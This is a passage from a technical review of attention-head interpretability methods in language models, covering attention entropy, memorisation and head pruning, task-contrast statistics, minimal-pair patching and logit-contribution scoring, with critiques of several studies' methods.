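A model can also combine information before it reaches the position where a researcher measures entropy. Xue and colleagues showed models a series of letters and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had far too much influence. When they reasoned in writing first, every letter had nearly the same influence, but the answer position's attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last. In the reasoning texts the researchers inspected, the models recounted the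 letters and wrote down intermediate counts, and the answer position attended partly to those counts. Measuring entropy only at the answer would therefore show narrow attention to the letters, although the answer drew on all of them.

### Attention on memorised text

The most detailed test of narrow recall is *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro. They compared attention on memorised and non-memorised training texts in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads, and GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads and 1.5 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised if it was $k$-extractable, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 50. For Pythia, they drew 20,000 memorised sequences from a public list. For GPT-2-XL, they tested its training corpus and found 4,800 to 5,590 memorised sequences, depending on $k$. The comparison group was an equal number of training sequences that the model did not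 continue exactly.

| | Pythia-2.8B, memorised | Pythia-2.8B, not memorised | GPT-2-XL, memorised | GPT-2-XL, not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy per head (nats) | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Saturated rows (millions) | 22.9 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 23.0 |
| Average logit margin | 8.79 | 2.01 | 7.68 | 2.02 |

Attention was narrower on memorised text, by 0.13 nats per head (about 6%) in Pythia-2.8B and 0.02 nats (about 2%) in GPT-2-XL. Saturation differed much more, with 1.40 times as many saturated rows on memorised text in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times as many in GPT-2-XL. Extreme concentration therefore became more common even though the typical row changed little. The printed entropy formula leaves out each token's attention to itself, so taken literally it would score a head that splits its attention evenly between the current token and the previous one at 0.35 nats instead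 of 0.69.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also measured cross-head agreement, the number of times different heads put their largest weight on the same position. Among saturated heads, agreement was much higher on memorised text. They interpret this as many heads sending a coordinated signal towards the memorised continuation. However, their definitions of both saturation and agreement include the first token. If more heads use the first token as a sink on memorised text, both measures rise even if no head reads useful content.

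The logit margin is the difference between the two highest next-token scores. A margin of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up, while a margin of 2.01 makes it about 7 times as probable. The models' predictions were therefore far more certain for memorised continuations.

This difference in certainty makes the attention results hard to interpret, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not match the two groups for predictability. The memorised texts are those the model continues correctly at every step, while it goes wrong at least once on the others. Extractable Pythia texts also include repeating and counting sequences, where narrow attention may only show that the model is following a pattern. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge the problem and leave a matched comparison to future work.

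Li and colleagues provide some evidence that certainty alone does not narrow attention. If it did, attention entropy would rise with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Across 97,995 tokens of mathematical reasoning, they found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.19), with attention slightly broader where the model was more certain. But they averaged the heads in one layer of one model, on text the model had generated itself, so the objection still needs a direct test.

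Even a perfectly matched comparison would show only that attention is narrower on memorised texts, not which heads recall them. The averages cover every head in the model, so a gap of 0.13 nats could come from a large change in a few heads or a small change in all of them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not label any individual head as a recall head.

### Pruning heads to reduce memorisation

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro then removed heads to see whether the models would still recite memorised texts. They looked for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at an ordinary language task, rather than choosing heads by entropy.

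They gave each head an on-off gate and froze the rest of the model. The gate multiplies the head's output $z$ by 1 or 0, depending on a trainable number $\alpha$:

$$z' = b\,z, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(\alpha) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every $\alpha$ started at 5, so all the heads were on at first. Training minimised

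$$\max\bigl(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}} - \ln r\bigr) + \lambda \sum \sigma(\alpha)$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss with and without the gates, and $r$ is the permitted increase in perplexity. They set $r$ to 1, so any increase in loss counted against a set of gates. The second term rewards turning heads off, with $\lambda$ set to 0.0001. A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so they used the hard gates to run the model and the smooth function $\sigma(\alpha)$ to update $\alpha$. After 1,000 steps on batches of eight texts, they kept the set of gates that had done best on any single batch, relative to the full model.

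They repeated this with two benchmarks. WikiText-103 measures perplexity on Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA measures how often a model predicts the last word of a passage. As a baseline, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged five runs. The table shows how many memorised texts each model still reproduced at $k = 32$.

| Model and benchmark | Heads kept | Memorised texts before pruning | After gated pruning | After random pruning | Benchmark score: before / gated / random |
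|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, WikiText | 471 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B, WikiText | 628 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiText | 650 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 |
| GPT-2-XL, LAMBADA | 642 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 | 61.3% / 61.5% / 20.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, LAMBADA | 775 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 | 74.9% / 75.4% / 36.2% |
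| Pythia-6.9B, LAMBADA | 780 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 | 78.1% / 77.6% / 41.0% |

(WikiText scores are perplexities, where lower is better. LAMBADA scores are accuracies.)

Gated pruning sharply reduced recitation and left benchmark scores about the same or better. For GPT-2-XL with WikiText, removing 729 heads cut the number of reproduced texts by 91.5%. Random pruning reduced recitation by similar amounts but ruined the models' general ability to predict text.

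The random baseline for GPT-2-XL has what appears to be an error: the same counts at all three values of $k$ (140, 330 and 910) in the WikiText table, where 729 heads were removed, and in the LAMBADA table, where 558 were. Averages of five random runs are very unlikely to match at all three values when the number of heads removed differs. At least one set of counts is probably wrong, so the GPT-2-XL comparison with random pruning is unreliable. The Pythia rows do not have this problem.

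For Pythia, the choice of heads made a large difference to the benchmark scores and a smaller one to recitation. This is poor evidence for a special group of recall heads. Selecting heads with the two benchmarks also gave two different sets, and removing either set reduced recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism.

Exact recitation is also fragile. If a pruned model had a 94% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would reproduce only 14% of 32-token continuations, about the share that Pythia-2.8B still recited after WikiText pruning. A slight loss of accuracy on each token could therefore cause most of the fall in recitation, even if the model still stored the texts. Consistent with this, the logit margin in Pythia-2.8B fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised text, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on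 other text.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's score only on the benchmark they used to choose its heads. The gates may have partly adapted the model to Wikipedia prose, which would explain why perplexity improved. Such a model might be worse at reciting other kinds of text.

The heads that remained after pruning attended more broadly. Average entropy on memorised text rose from 2.08 to 3.65 nats in Pythia-2.8B and from 1.27 to 3.53 in GPT-2-XL. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that removing heads changed the input to later layers. They rule out the simpler explanation, that pruning removed the narrow heads, because the gates were not trained on entropy. That does not follow, since narrow heads may be easier to remove for other reasons. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating single heads that attend heavily to the first token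 barely changes accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so a search for redundant heads would tend to remove them.

The reported totals show that removing narrow heads could account for most of the rise. Before pruning, the entropies of all 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B added up to 2,130 nats on memorised text. The 628 heads that remained after pruning could therefore have averaged at most 3.39 nats beforehand, and only if every removed head had an entropy of zero. They averaged 3.65 nats afterwards, so their attention did broaden, but perhaps by only about a quarter of a nat.

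Pruning also reduced the differences between memorised and other text. The saturation ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.22 in Pythia-2.8B and from 1.76 to 1.32 in GPT-2-XL. The entropy gap shrank to 0.04 nats in Pythia-2.8B but reversed in GPT-2-XL, where attention became 0.10 nats broader on memorised text than on other text, even though memorised text still produced more saturated rows. The sign of the entropy gap therefore does not reliably indicate recitation, even within one model.

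### Sorting heads by an entropy threshold

Other researchers label individual heads by choosing cut-offs for entropy. Chen and colleagues measured the normalised entropy of every head in Qwen3-0.6B on 11 tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about long documents. They called a head high-entropy if it scored above 0.5 on all 11 tasks and low-entropy if it scored below 0.06 on all of them. Four heads qualified as high-entropy and three as low-entropy. The model has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), so this rule leaves 98% of them unlabelled.

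The low-entropy heads mostly behaved as sinks or attended to nearby tokens, while the high-entropy heads attended to relevant words throughout the prompt. Masking the four high-entropy heads cut the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 27 to 5, and the score on MMLU from 50.5 to 18. Masking the three low-entropy heads reduced these scores to 25 and 46, about as much as masking randomly chosen heads did. Chen and colleagues conclude that high-entropy heads are hubs for reasoning.

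However, three of the four high-entropy heads are in the first layer, and neither of the two random sets of four includes a head from that layer. Damage there affects everything the model computes later, so the result may be due more to the layer than to the entropy. One random set also contains the fourth high-entropy head, which it was supposed to exclude.

Chen and colleagues trained another model from scratch and found that every head in its first layer had a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout training. They took this as a sign that the heads were unspecialised, and excluded the first layer when choosing where to add computation. If the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B is similar, its high-entropy heads may attend broadly because they are unspecialised.

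*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) combines entropy with position to sort 100 heads in a model that passes text through the same five layers six times.

| Label | Rule | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Entropy below 1.0 nats | 2 |
| Previous-token | More than 0.35 of attention on the token before | 3 |
| Self-attention | More than 0.35 of attention on the current token | 2 |
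| Broad | Entropy above 4.0 nats | 7 |
| General | None of the above | 86 |

The rules leave 86% of heads in the "general" group, and a head can satisfy more than one rule. Hegazy and colleagues' clearest specialist has an entropy of 0.30 nats and puts 0.88 of its attention on the previous token, so it is both "sharp" and "previous-token". Their summary also gives different totals of 14 previous-token heads, 11 self-attention heads and 8 broad heads.

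A single entropy threshold can label every head, but the label may be a poor guide to what the head does. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide heads to speed up models on long texts. They call a head rigid if its entropy never exceeds 0.00001 nats in any segment of the text, and dynamic otherwise. A head's entropy is that low only if more than 99.9999% of its attention is on one position. A head with 99% of its attention on a single token therefore counts as dynamic, though almost anyone would call it narrow.

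Xu and colleagues also found that the same head in Llama-3.1-8B can be rigid on one text and dynamic on another, and they argue against labelling heads in advance. They calculated entropy from a condensed version of the attention grid, based on the largest and smallest query and key values in each segment, which might cause some of the switching. Chen and colleagues found similar entropy patterns across their 11 tasks. The two results are compatible because a head can stay fairly narrow on every text and still cross a threshold as strict as 0.00001.

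### What a low score can and cannot label

Entropy measures how narrowly a head attends on a particular text. If a head still attends narrowly after the researcher has removed any sinks and compared texts of equal length, it depends on a few positions. This can help researchers decide which heads to inspect, but it does not show whether a head is recalling memorised text.

Heads that copy from the prompt also attend narrowly. *INTRYGUE* (2026) explains that after a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head attends strongly to "B" and predicts it as the next token. The standard test for these heads uses repeated random tokens, which the model cannot have memorised, so a head could have near-zero entropy throughout the test without recalling anything from training.

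Induction heads can also attend narrowly when there is nothing to copy. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes small models trained on random tokens followed by a repeated one. Their induction heads attended to the token they needed to copy when the next token was predictable, but could attend to the marker at the start of the text when it was not. Such a head has low entropy in both cases but contributes to the answer only when it copies.

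Entropy also doesn't measure what a head writes, because the formula contains the attention weights but not the value vectors or $W_O$. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that a sink token's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens, but entropy doesn't capture that difference. It also can't distinguish a Name Mover from an equally narrow Negative Name Mover. To separate heads like these, researchers have to measure what each one contributes to the answer.

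## Comparing each head's activity on recall and reasoning tasks

Entropy on one kind of text cannot distinguish a recall head from any other head with narrow attention. Researchers can learn more by giving the model some prompts that need recall and others that need reasoning, then looking for heads that behave differently on the two. Such a head has a task preference, but it has a function only if the model needs it to do the task.

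### From two sets of prompts to a label

The researcher runs every prompt through the model and records a number for each head, such as its attention entropy at the last token. With 30 prompts per task, each head has 30 recall values and 30 reasoning values. The Mann–Whitney U test compares all 900 pairs of one recall value and one reasoning value, and counts how often the recall value is higher. If the task made no difference, the recall value would be higher in about half the pairs, and the share would fall below 35% or rise above 65% only about 5% of the time.

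Testing every head separately produces false positives. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, has 784 heads (28 in each of 28 layers), so about 39 would pass a 5% significance test even if no head distinguished the tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. Some activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

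The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first $k$ heads. On average, no more than a share $\alpha$ of the accepted heads should be false positives. With 784 heads and $\alpha$ = 0.01, a single accepted head would need a p-value below 0.000013, but the 583rd would need one below only 0.0074. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies a correction of this kind across all heads and training checkpoints when it looks for heads that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous noun's meaning. In a model with 410 million parameters, 11 heads passed.

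Significance shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is large. Cohen's $d$ measures its size by dividing the difference between the two averages by $\sigma_p$, the pooled standard deviation within the tasks:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{recall}} - \mu_{\text{reasoning}}}{\sigma_p}$$

Suppose a head's entropy averages 1.8 nats on recall prompts and 2.0 on reasoning prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $d$ is −0.5, and the head's entropy is higher on a random reasoning prompt than on a random recall prompt about 64% of the time. With 30 prompts per task, this difference is borderline significant at the 5% level. With 3,000 per task, a $d$ of about −0.05 would be equally borderline, although entropy would be higher on the reasoning prompt only 51% of the time.

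Five-fold cross-validation checks whether a label depends on a few odd prompts. The researcher divides the prompts into five parts and repeats the analysis five times, leaving out a different part each time. Any two repeats share three-quarters of their prompts, so they tend to agree. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) uses a stricter check, choosing heads on half the prompts and testing them on the other half. Neither check detects a flaw that runs through the whole prompt set. If the reasoning prompts are all longer than the recall prompts, a head that responds to length gets the same label every time.

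### Sixty prompts and 583 labelled heads

Fartale and colleagues applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. They generated some of the prompts from the same facts about countries, capitals and continents. Others were puzzles like those in linguistics olympiads.

At the last token of each prompt, the study recorded the entropy and concentration of attention, the size of each layer's hidden state and MLP output, and the sparsity of the activations. It used the Mann–Whitney test to compare the tasks and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 1% for heads and layers. A label counted as consistent if it stayed the same in at least 80% of the folds.

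| Label | Heads | Share of all 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall-specialised | 239 | 30% |
| Reasoning-specialised | 219 | 28% |
| Mixed | 125 | 16% |
| No consistent label | 201 | 26% |

Fartale and colleagues report that 74% of heads have a significant task preference, but this includes the mixed heads, and 58% are labelled for one task. About a third of MLP neurons passed a stricter test, which required $|d| > 1$ and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value below 0.0001. The recall neurons clustered around layer 4 and the reasoning neurons around layer 22.

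Zeroing or replacing the activations of the recall-specialised layers, heads and neurons together lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling a random set of the same size lowered both by 2%.

### Testing the result

The paper's methods section describes only one Qwen model, and its conclusion leaves LLaMA and Mistral to future work, even though the abstract reports a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families.

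The reported layers also don't match the stated pattern, in which layers 0–6 serve recall, layers 7–16 are mixed and layers 17–27 serve reasoning. The table of consistently specialised layers lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning, and two of these are among the earliest in the model. Of the 11 late layers, three (17, 19 and 25) are listed for recall and only one for reasoning. Layer 22, where the reasoning neurons cluster, is on neither list.

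Prompt length could account for many of the head labels. Fartale and colleagues say they balanced length, but their sample recall question, "What is the capital of France?", has 6 words, and the reasoning question built from the same facts has 17. The sample olympiad puzzle is even longer. It gives seven sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with translations, and asks for three more.

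In an untrained model, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an entropy of 1.9 nats on a 7-token question and 5.3 nats on a 200-token puzzle, so all 784 heads could look reasoning-specialised. Fartale and colleagues found that their layer results held under different normalisations, but normalised entropy can also vary with prompt length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, which would show how many labels come from the prompts alone.

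The prompts also mix reasoning with prompt retrieval. The sample reasoning question says that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model can copy "Europe" from the question, or recall that Paris is in Europe without using the question's premises. The Chickasaw puzzle requires more composition, but the model may still be able to copy the words. To translate "The cat stinks", it can take "Kowi'at" from one example and "shoha" from another. A prompt-retrieval head could therefore be labelled a reasoning head on either kind of prompt.

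The accuracy drops rest on very few questions. With 30 questions per task, 14% or 15% is four or five questions. An exact McNemar test, which *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) uses for this kind of before-and-after comparison, considers only the questions whose outcome changed. If five answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the two-sided p-value would be

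$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.06$$

With four, the p-value would be 0.13. Even in the best case, neither drop would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level on a single run of 30 questions.

It is also unclear how much of the model Fartale and colleagues disabled. Their recall list contains 15 of the 28 layers and 239 heads, and removing all of these should ruin reasoning too. In the pruning experiments on Pythia-2.8B, removing a random quarter of the heads cut accuracy on LAMBADA by about half. When Fartale and colleagues disabled a random set, the loss was only 2%, which suggests that they disabled a small part of what they had labelled. Most of the labels would then be untested. In any case, they disabled layers, heads and neurons together, so the drops can't be attributed to the heads.

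They do not report accuracy before the intervention either. This matters because accuracy can barely fall on a task that the model nearly always fails. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could still fall.

### A task preference is not a function

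The method of comparing tasks to find specialised components comes from neuroscience, where a "contrast localiser" finds brain regions that are more active in one condition than in another. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. It compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and hard sums with easy ones. The units it studied were single values in each layer's output rather than heads. It zeroed the 1% of units with the highest activation for a task, and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the lowest 1% or a random 1%.

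Removing the highest units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest units did significantly more damage. The units chosen with sums also mattered more for questions about beliefs than those chosen with stories about beliefs. Each story set had only ten examples, so better prompts might give better results. But *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) also found many units that were highly active but mattered little for the task.

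Contrasts sometimes find units that matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses them to find units involved in grammar. Ablating the top 0.5% of units lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. For the top 5%, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage would have come from removing any set of units that size.

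Even when ablating a chosen set does more damage than ablating a random one, the damage may not be specific to the task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes this objection to earlier work on a "language network", where zeroing a few neurons with unusually large activations might have harmed the model in general. Huang's results show the same problem in attention heads. The five heads that mattered most for a copying task on 100 examples also mattered on 100 new ones, where ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two sets of examples (correlation 0.974). But the five heads also mattered for addition, and their extra effect on copying relative to addition was not significantly larger than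 that of random heads (p = 0.078). On a larger sample of 500 examples, the evidence for a difference was weaker still (p = 0.274).

A head can also look useful for a task without helping the model answer correctly. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) gave Pythia 1B prompts like the one about Mary and John and found the five heads that attended most selectively to the right name. Ablating them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 90.4%. Ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. A head that attends to the previous token in any text might be no more active on this task than on others, so a comparison between tasks could miss the heads that most affect accuracy.

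Ma, Wang and colleagues (*Cognitive Mirrors*, 2025) directly tested labels for recall and prompt retrieval. They divided 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and labelled each with one of eight functions. They then trained a classifier to predict the function from the heads' outputs, and ranked heads by how much they contributed to its predictions. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed close to the original when each group of heads was masked.

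| Heads masked | Llama3.1-8B, prompt retrieval | Llama3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, prompt retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Prompt-retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each group mattered mainly for its own task. In Llama3.1-8B, masking the recall heads disrupted recall, but masking the prompt-retrieval heads disrupted it slightly more. This may be because each prompt included the earlier questions and answers, which the model may have needed to read before it could recall the right fact. On a separate measure, answer similarity, masking the recall heads had the larger effect.

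### Changing one element at a time

One way to avoid comparing unlike prompts is to use minimal pairs, which differ in a single element. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 prompts about everyday events, each with two possible completions. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the model must choose whether the soup gets "colder" or "warmer". Replacing "soup" with "porridge" changes the content but not the right answer. Replacing "table" with "stove" reverses the answer, and they call this change an abstraction contrast. They made three substitutions of each kind for every prompt they scored.

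To score a head, they record its output on the changed prompt and insert it into a run on the original prompt, leaving everything else alone. They measure the effect on the logit difference, which is the score of the right completion $r^+$ minus that of the wrong one $r^-$:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(r^+) - \text{logit}(r^-), \qquad \Delta = \text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}}$$

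A head's content score $S^{\text{con}}$ is its average $\Delta$ over the content substitutions, and its abstraction score $S^{\text{abs}}$ is its average over the abstraction substitutions. Suppose the logit difference on the soup prompt is 2.0, and it falls to 1.8 when the head's output from the porridge prompt is inserted and to 0.5 when its output from the stove prompt is inserted. The head then scores 0.2 for content and 1.5 for abstraction. Studdiford and Lupyan rank heads by $S^{\text{con}} - S^{\text{abs}}$, so this head, at −1.3, would be near the abstraction-sensitive end. To cover 15 models, they estimated these effects from each head's direct contribution to the answer, after finding that such estimates closely matched real ablations.

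The ranking still reflects only the difference between the two scores, so a head that scores 2.0 on both gets the same rank as a head that scores 0 on both. It can also misplace a head that tracks the right answer but lowers that answer's score, as the Negative Name Movers do. Such a head would have a negative abstraction score, and subtracting a negative score moves the head towards the content-sensitive end, even if changing the content has no effect on it.

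In a separate test on gemma-2-27b-it, Studdiford and Lupyan selected the heads with the most influence on the model's choice and changed their outputs as a group. Content substitutions affected the answer more than abstraction substitutions in all 11 prompt categories (p < 0.001 in each). The median $d$ was 0.44, so for normally distributed data a content substitution would have the larger effect about 62% of the time. The most influential heads therefore responded to both kinds of change, but moderately more to content.

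They then zeroed the highest-ranked heads of each type, in sets of every size up to half the model's heads, and compared the results with the average for five random sets. They drew the random heads from outside both groups, although this is impossible once each group contains more than a third of the heads. The table gives the estimated difference between removing content-sensitive heads and removing the other heads.

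| Models and measure | Compared with random heads | Compared with abstraction-sensitive heads |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models, logit difference | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| 15 models, correlation with human accuracy | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| gemma-4-12b-it, logit difference | +0.65 | −0.42 |
| gemma-4-12b-it, correlation with human accuracy | −0.21 | −0.20 |

Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads did more damage than removing abstraction-sensitive or random heads. Abstraction-sensitive heads were chosen because they respond to the detail that decides the answer, but removing them did about as much damage as removing random heads. In gemma-4-12b-it, however, removing random heads lowered the logit difference more than removing content-sensitive heads did.

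A higher logit difference does not always mean that a model is working better. On the prompt with soup on the table, gemma-3-27b favoured the wrong answer, "warmer", by 30 logits. Damage that weakened all of a model's preferences would shrink its preference for the wrong answer on such a prompt, and so raise its score.

The results are more consistent for the correlation between model and human accuracy. Studdiford and Lupyan had given the same prompts to people, who, like the models, found some wordings harder than others. Removing content-sensitive heads weakened this correlation more than removing the other groups did, both in gemma-4-12b-it and across the 15 models. These heads therefore affect which prompts a model gets right, even where their effect on its overall score is unclear.

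### What minimal pairs control for

The two designs leave different explanations open for why a head receives its label.

| Possible explanation | Separate tasks (Fartale and colleagues) | Minimal pairs (Studdiford and Lupyan) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Open | Mostly removed |
| Topic and vocabulary | Open | Limited to the words that change |
| Question format | Open | Removed |
| Answer available to copy | Open | Removed, because every prompt lists both completions |
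| Difficulty | Open | Reduced, but changing one noun can affect accuracy |
| Size of the change | Does not apply | Open, because some abstraction substitutions replace more words |

Minimal pairs remove the most serious problems with the 60-prompt study, but they measure whether a head is sensitive to content or abstraction, not whether it recalls or composes. A content-sensitive head might only copy the word "soup" from the prompt to the answer, without recalling anything. An abstraction-sensitive head might detect the word "stove" without combining it with anything.

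Researchers could adapt the method to recall and composition. An invented example is the prompt "Ines lives in Rome. Tom lives in Paris. The one who lives in Italy is". Swapping the two names changes the answer from Ines to Tom, and so does swapping the two cities. All three prompts have the same words and length. A head that helps the model recall which country a city is in should respond when the cities are swapped, but much less when the names are. A head that carries the chosen name to the answer should respond to both swaps. To find the first kind of head, researchers would have to measure its effect through later layers as well as its direct effect on the answer.

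## Scoring heads by what they contribute to the answer

A head's logit contribution is how much its output raises or lowers the score of a given next token. It measures the head's effect on the answer more directly than attention entropy or comparisons between tasks, which can single out a head without showing whether it helps the model produce its answer. Researchers have used logit contribution and a related measure, relevance, to find heads that fetch answers from the prompt and heads that recall stored facts.

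### Counting copies

The score that Wu and colleagues used to find prompt-retrieval heads depends on attention alone. It is the share of the needle's tokens that a head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head copies a token when it attends most to that token as the model produces it. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They found that 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero.

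The score doesn't measure what a head writes, so it can be too high or too low. A Negative Name Mover could get a high score by attending to the right name as the model produces it, even though the head makes that name less likely. A head that reads one word and writes another would score zero, however much it helps.

This second error is common when a question doesn't repeat the wording of the text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such questions. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The answer, "Yuki", is in the needle, but to find it the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

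*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, by Gema, Alex and Minervini, reports that the top head's retrieval score was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. The scoring formula may explain some of this drop. If they kept the original denominator, a head that perfectly copied a two-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.17, though that is still well above 0.03.

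### The logit contribution of one position

The model computes the logit of a token $y$ by rescaling the final residual-stream vector and taking its dot product with $u_y$, the row of the final matrix that corresponds to $y$. The residual-stream vector is the sum of the components' outputs, so if we ignore the rescaling, each component contributes its own share of the logit.

A head's output is also a sum, with one term, $A_{ij} W_O v_j$, for each position $j$ it reads. Taking the dot product of one term with $u_y$ gives the logit contribution of position $j$ through that head:

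$$\phi_{ij}(y) = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

The first factor, the attention weight, depends on where the head reads. The second factor can be negative and depends on what the head writes when it reads there.

Gema and colleagues give the example of two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first puts 0.30 of its attention there, but its output has no component in the direction of "Yuki", so it contributes 0.30 × 0 = 0. The second puts only 0.08 of its attention there but contributes 1.3, so its second factor is about 16. Ranking by attention would put the first head higher, although only the second makes "Yuki" more likely. Adding 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki" makes it 3.7 times as probable relative to any token whose logit stays the same.

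That comparison with other tokens matters because a head that adds 1.3 to the logit of every name makes a name more likely but does not help the model choose "Yuki" over "Mary". Chughtai and colleagues measure logits relative to their average, which removes any amount a head adds to the whole vocabulary but would not remove an amount added only to names.

### What the direct path leaves out

The formula assumes that a head acts directly on the output, as if no later layer changed what it wrote. Gema and colleagues describe three ways this assumption can fail. The final rescaling changes the size of every contribution, although at any one step it affects all heads roughly equally and so doesn't change their ranking. Later heads may read what the head wrote and amplify, cancel or reverse it. Later MLP layers may also transform it. If a head writes "Rome" and an MLP layer converts this to "Italy",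 the head's direct contribution to "Italy" could be close to zero even though the answer depends on that head.

A tuned lens can partly correct for this. It is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that predicts the model's final logits from the residual stream at that layer. It can account for rescaling and some of the effects of later heads, but not for the non-linear processing in MLP layers.

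The formula also covers only the position where the model produces the answer. In the Mary and John circuit, the Name Movers write the name at that position, so they have large contributions. The heads that detect the repeated "John" write at an earlier position and get no score. The heads that steer attention away from "John" do write at the last position, but they work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend. A ranking by direct contribution would therefore favour heads at the end of a computation over the heads they depend on.

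### LOCOS, step by step

Gema and colleagues used the logit contribution to find prompt-retrieval heads, a method they call Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). They ran models on NoLiMa questions with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and kept the trials in which the output contained more than half of the right answer. At each step where a model produced a correct answer token, they calculated $\phi_{ij}$ for every head and position.

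They then compared the needle with the rest of the text. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\Phi^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{ij}, \qquad \Phi^{-} = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{ij}$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to match a stretch of text as long as the needle. A head's score is the average of $\Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-}$ over all correct answer tokens in the retained trials. If a head raises the answer by the same amount from every position, perhaps because the answer is a common word, the two terms cancel.

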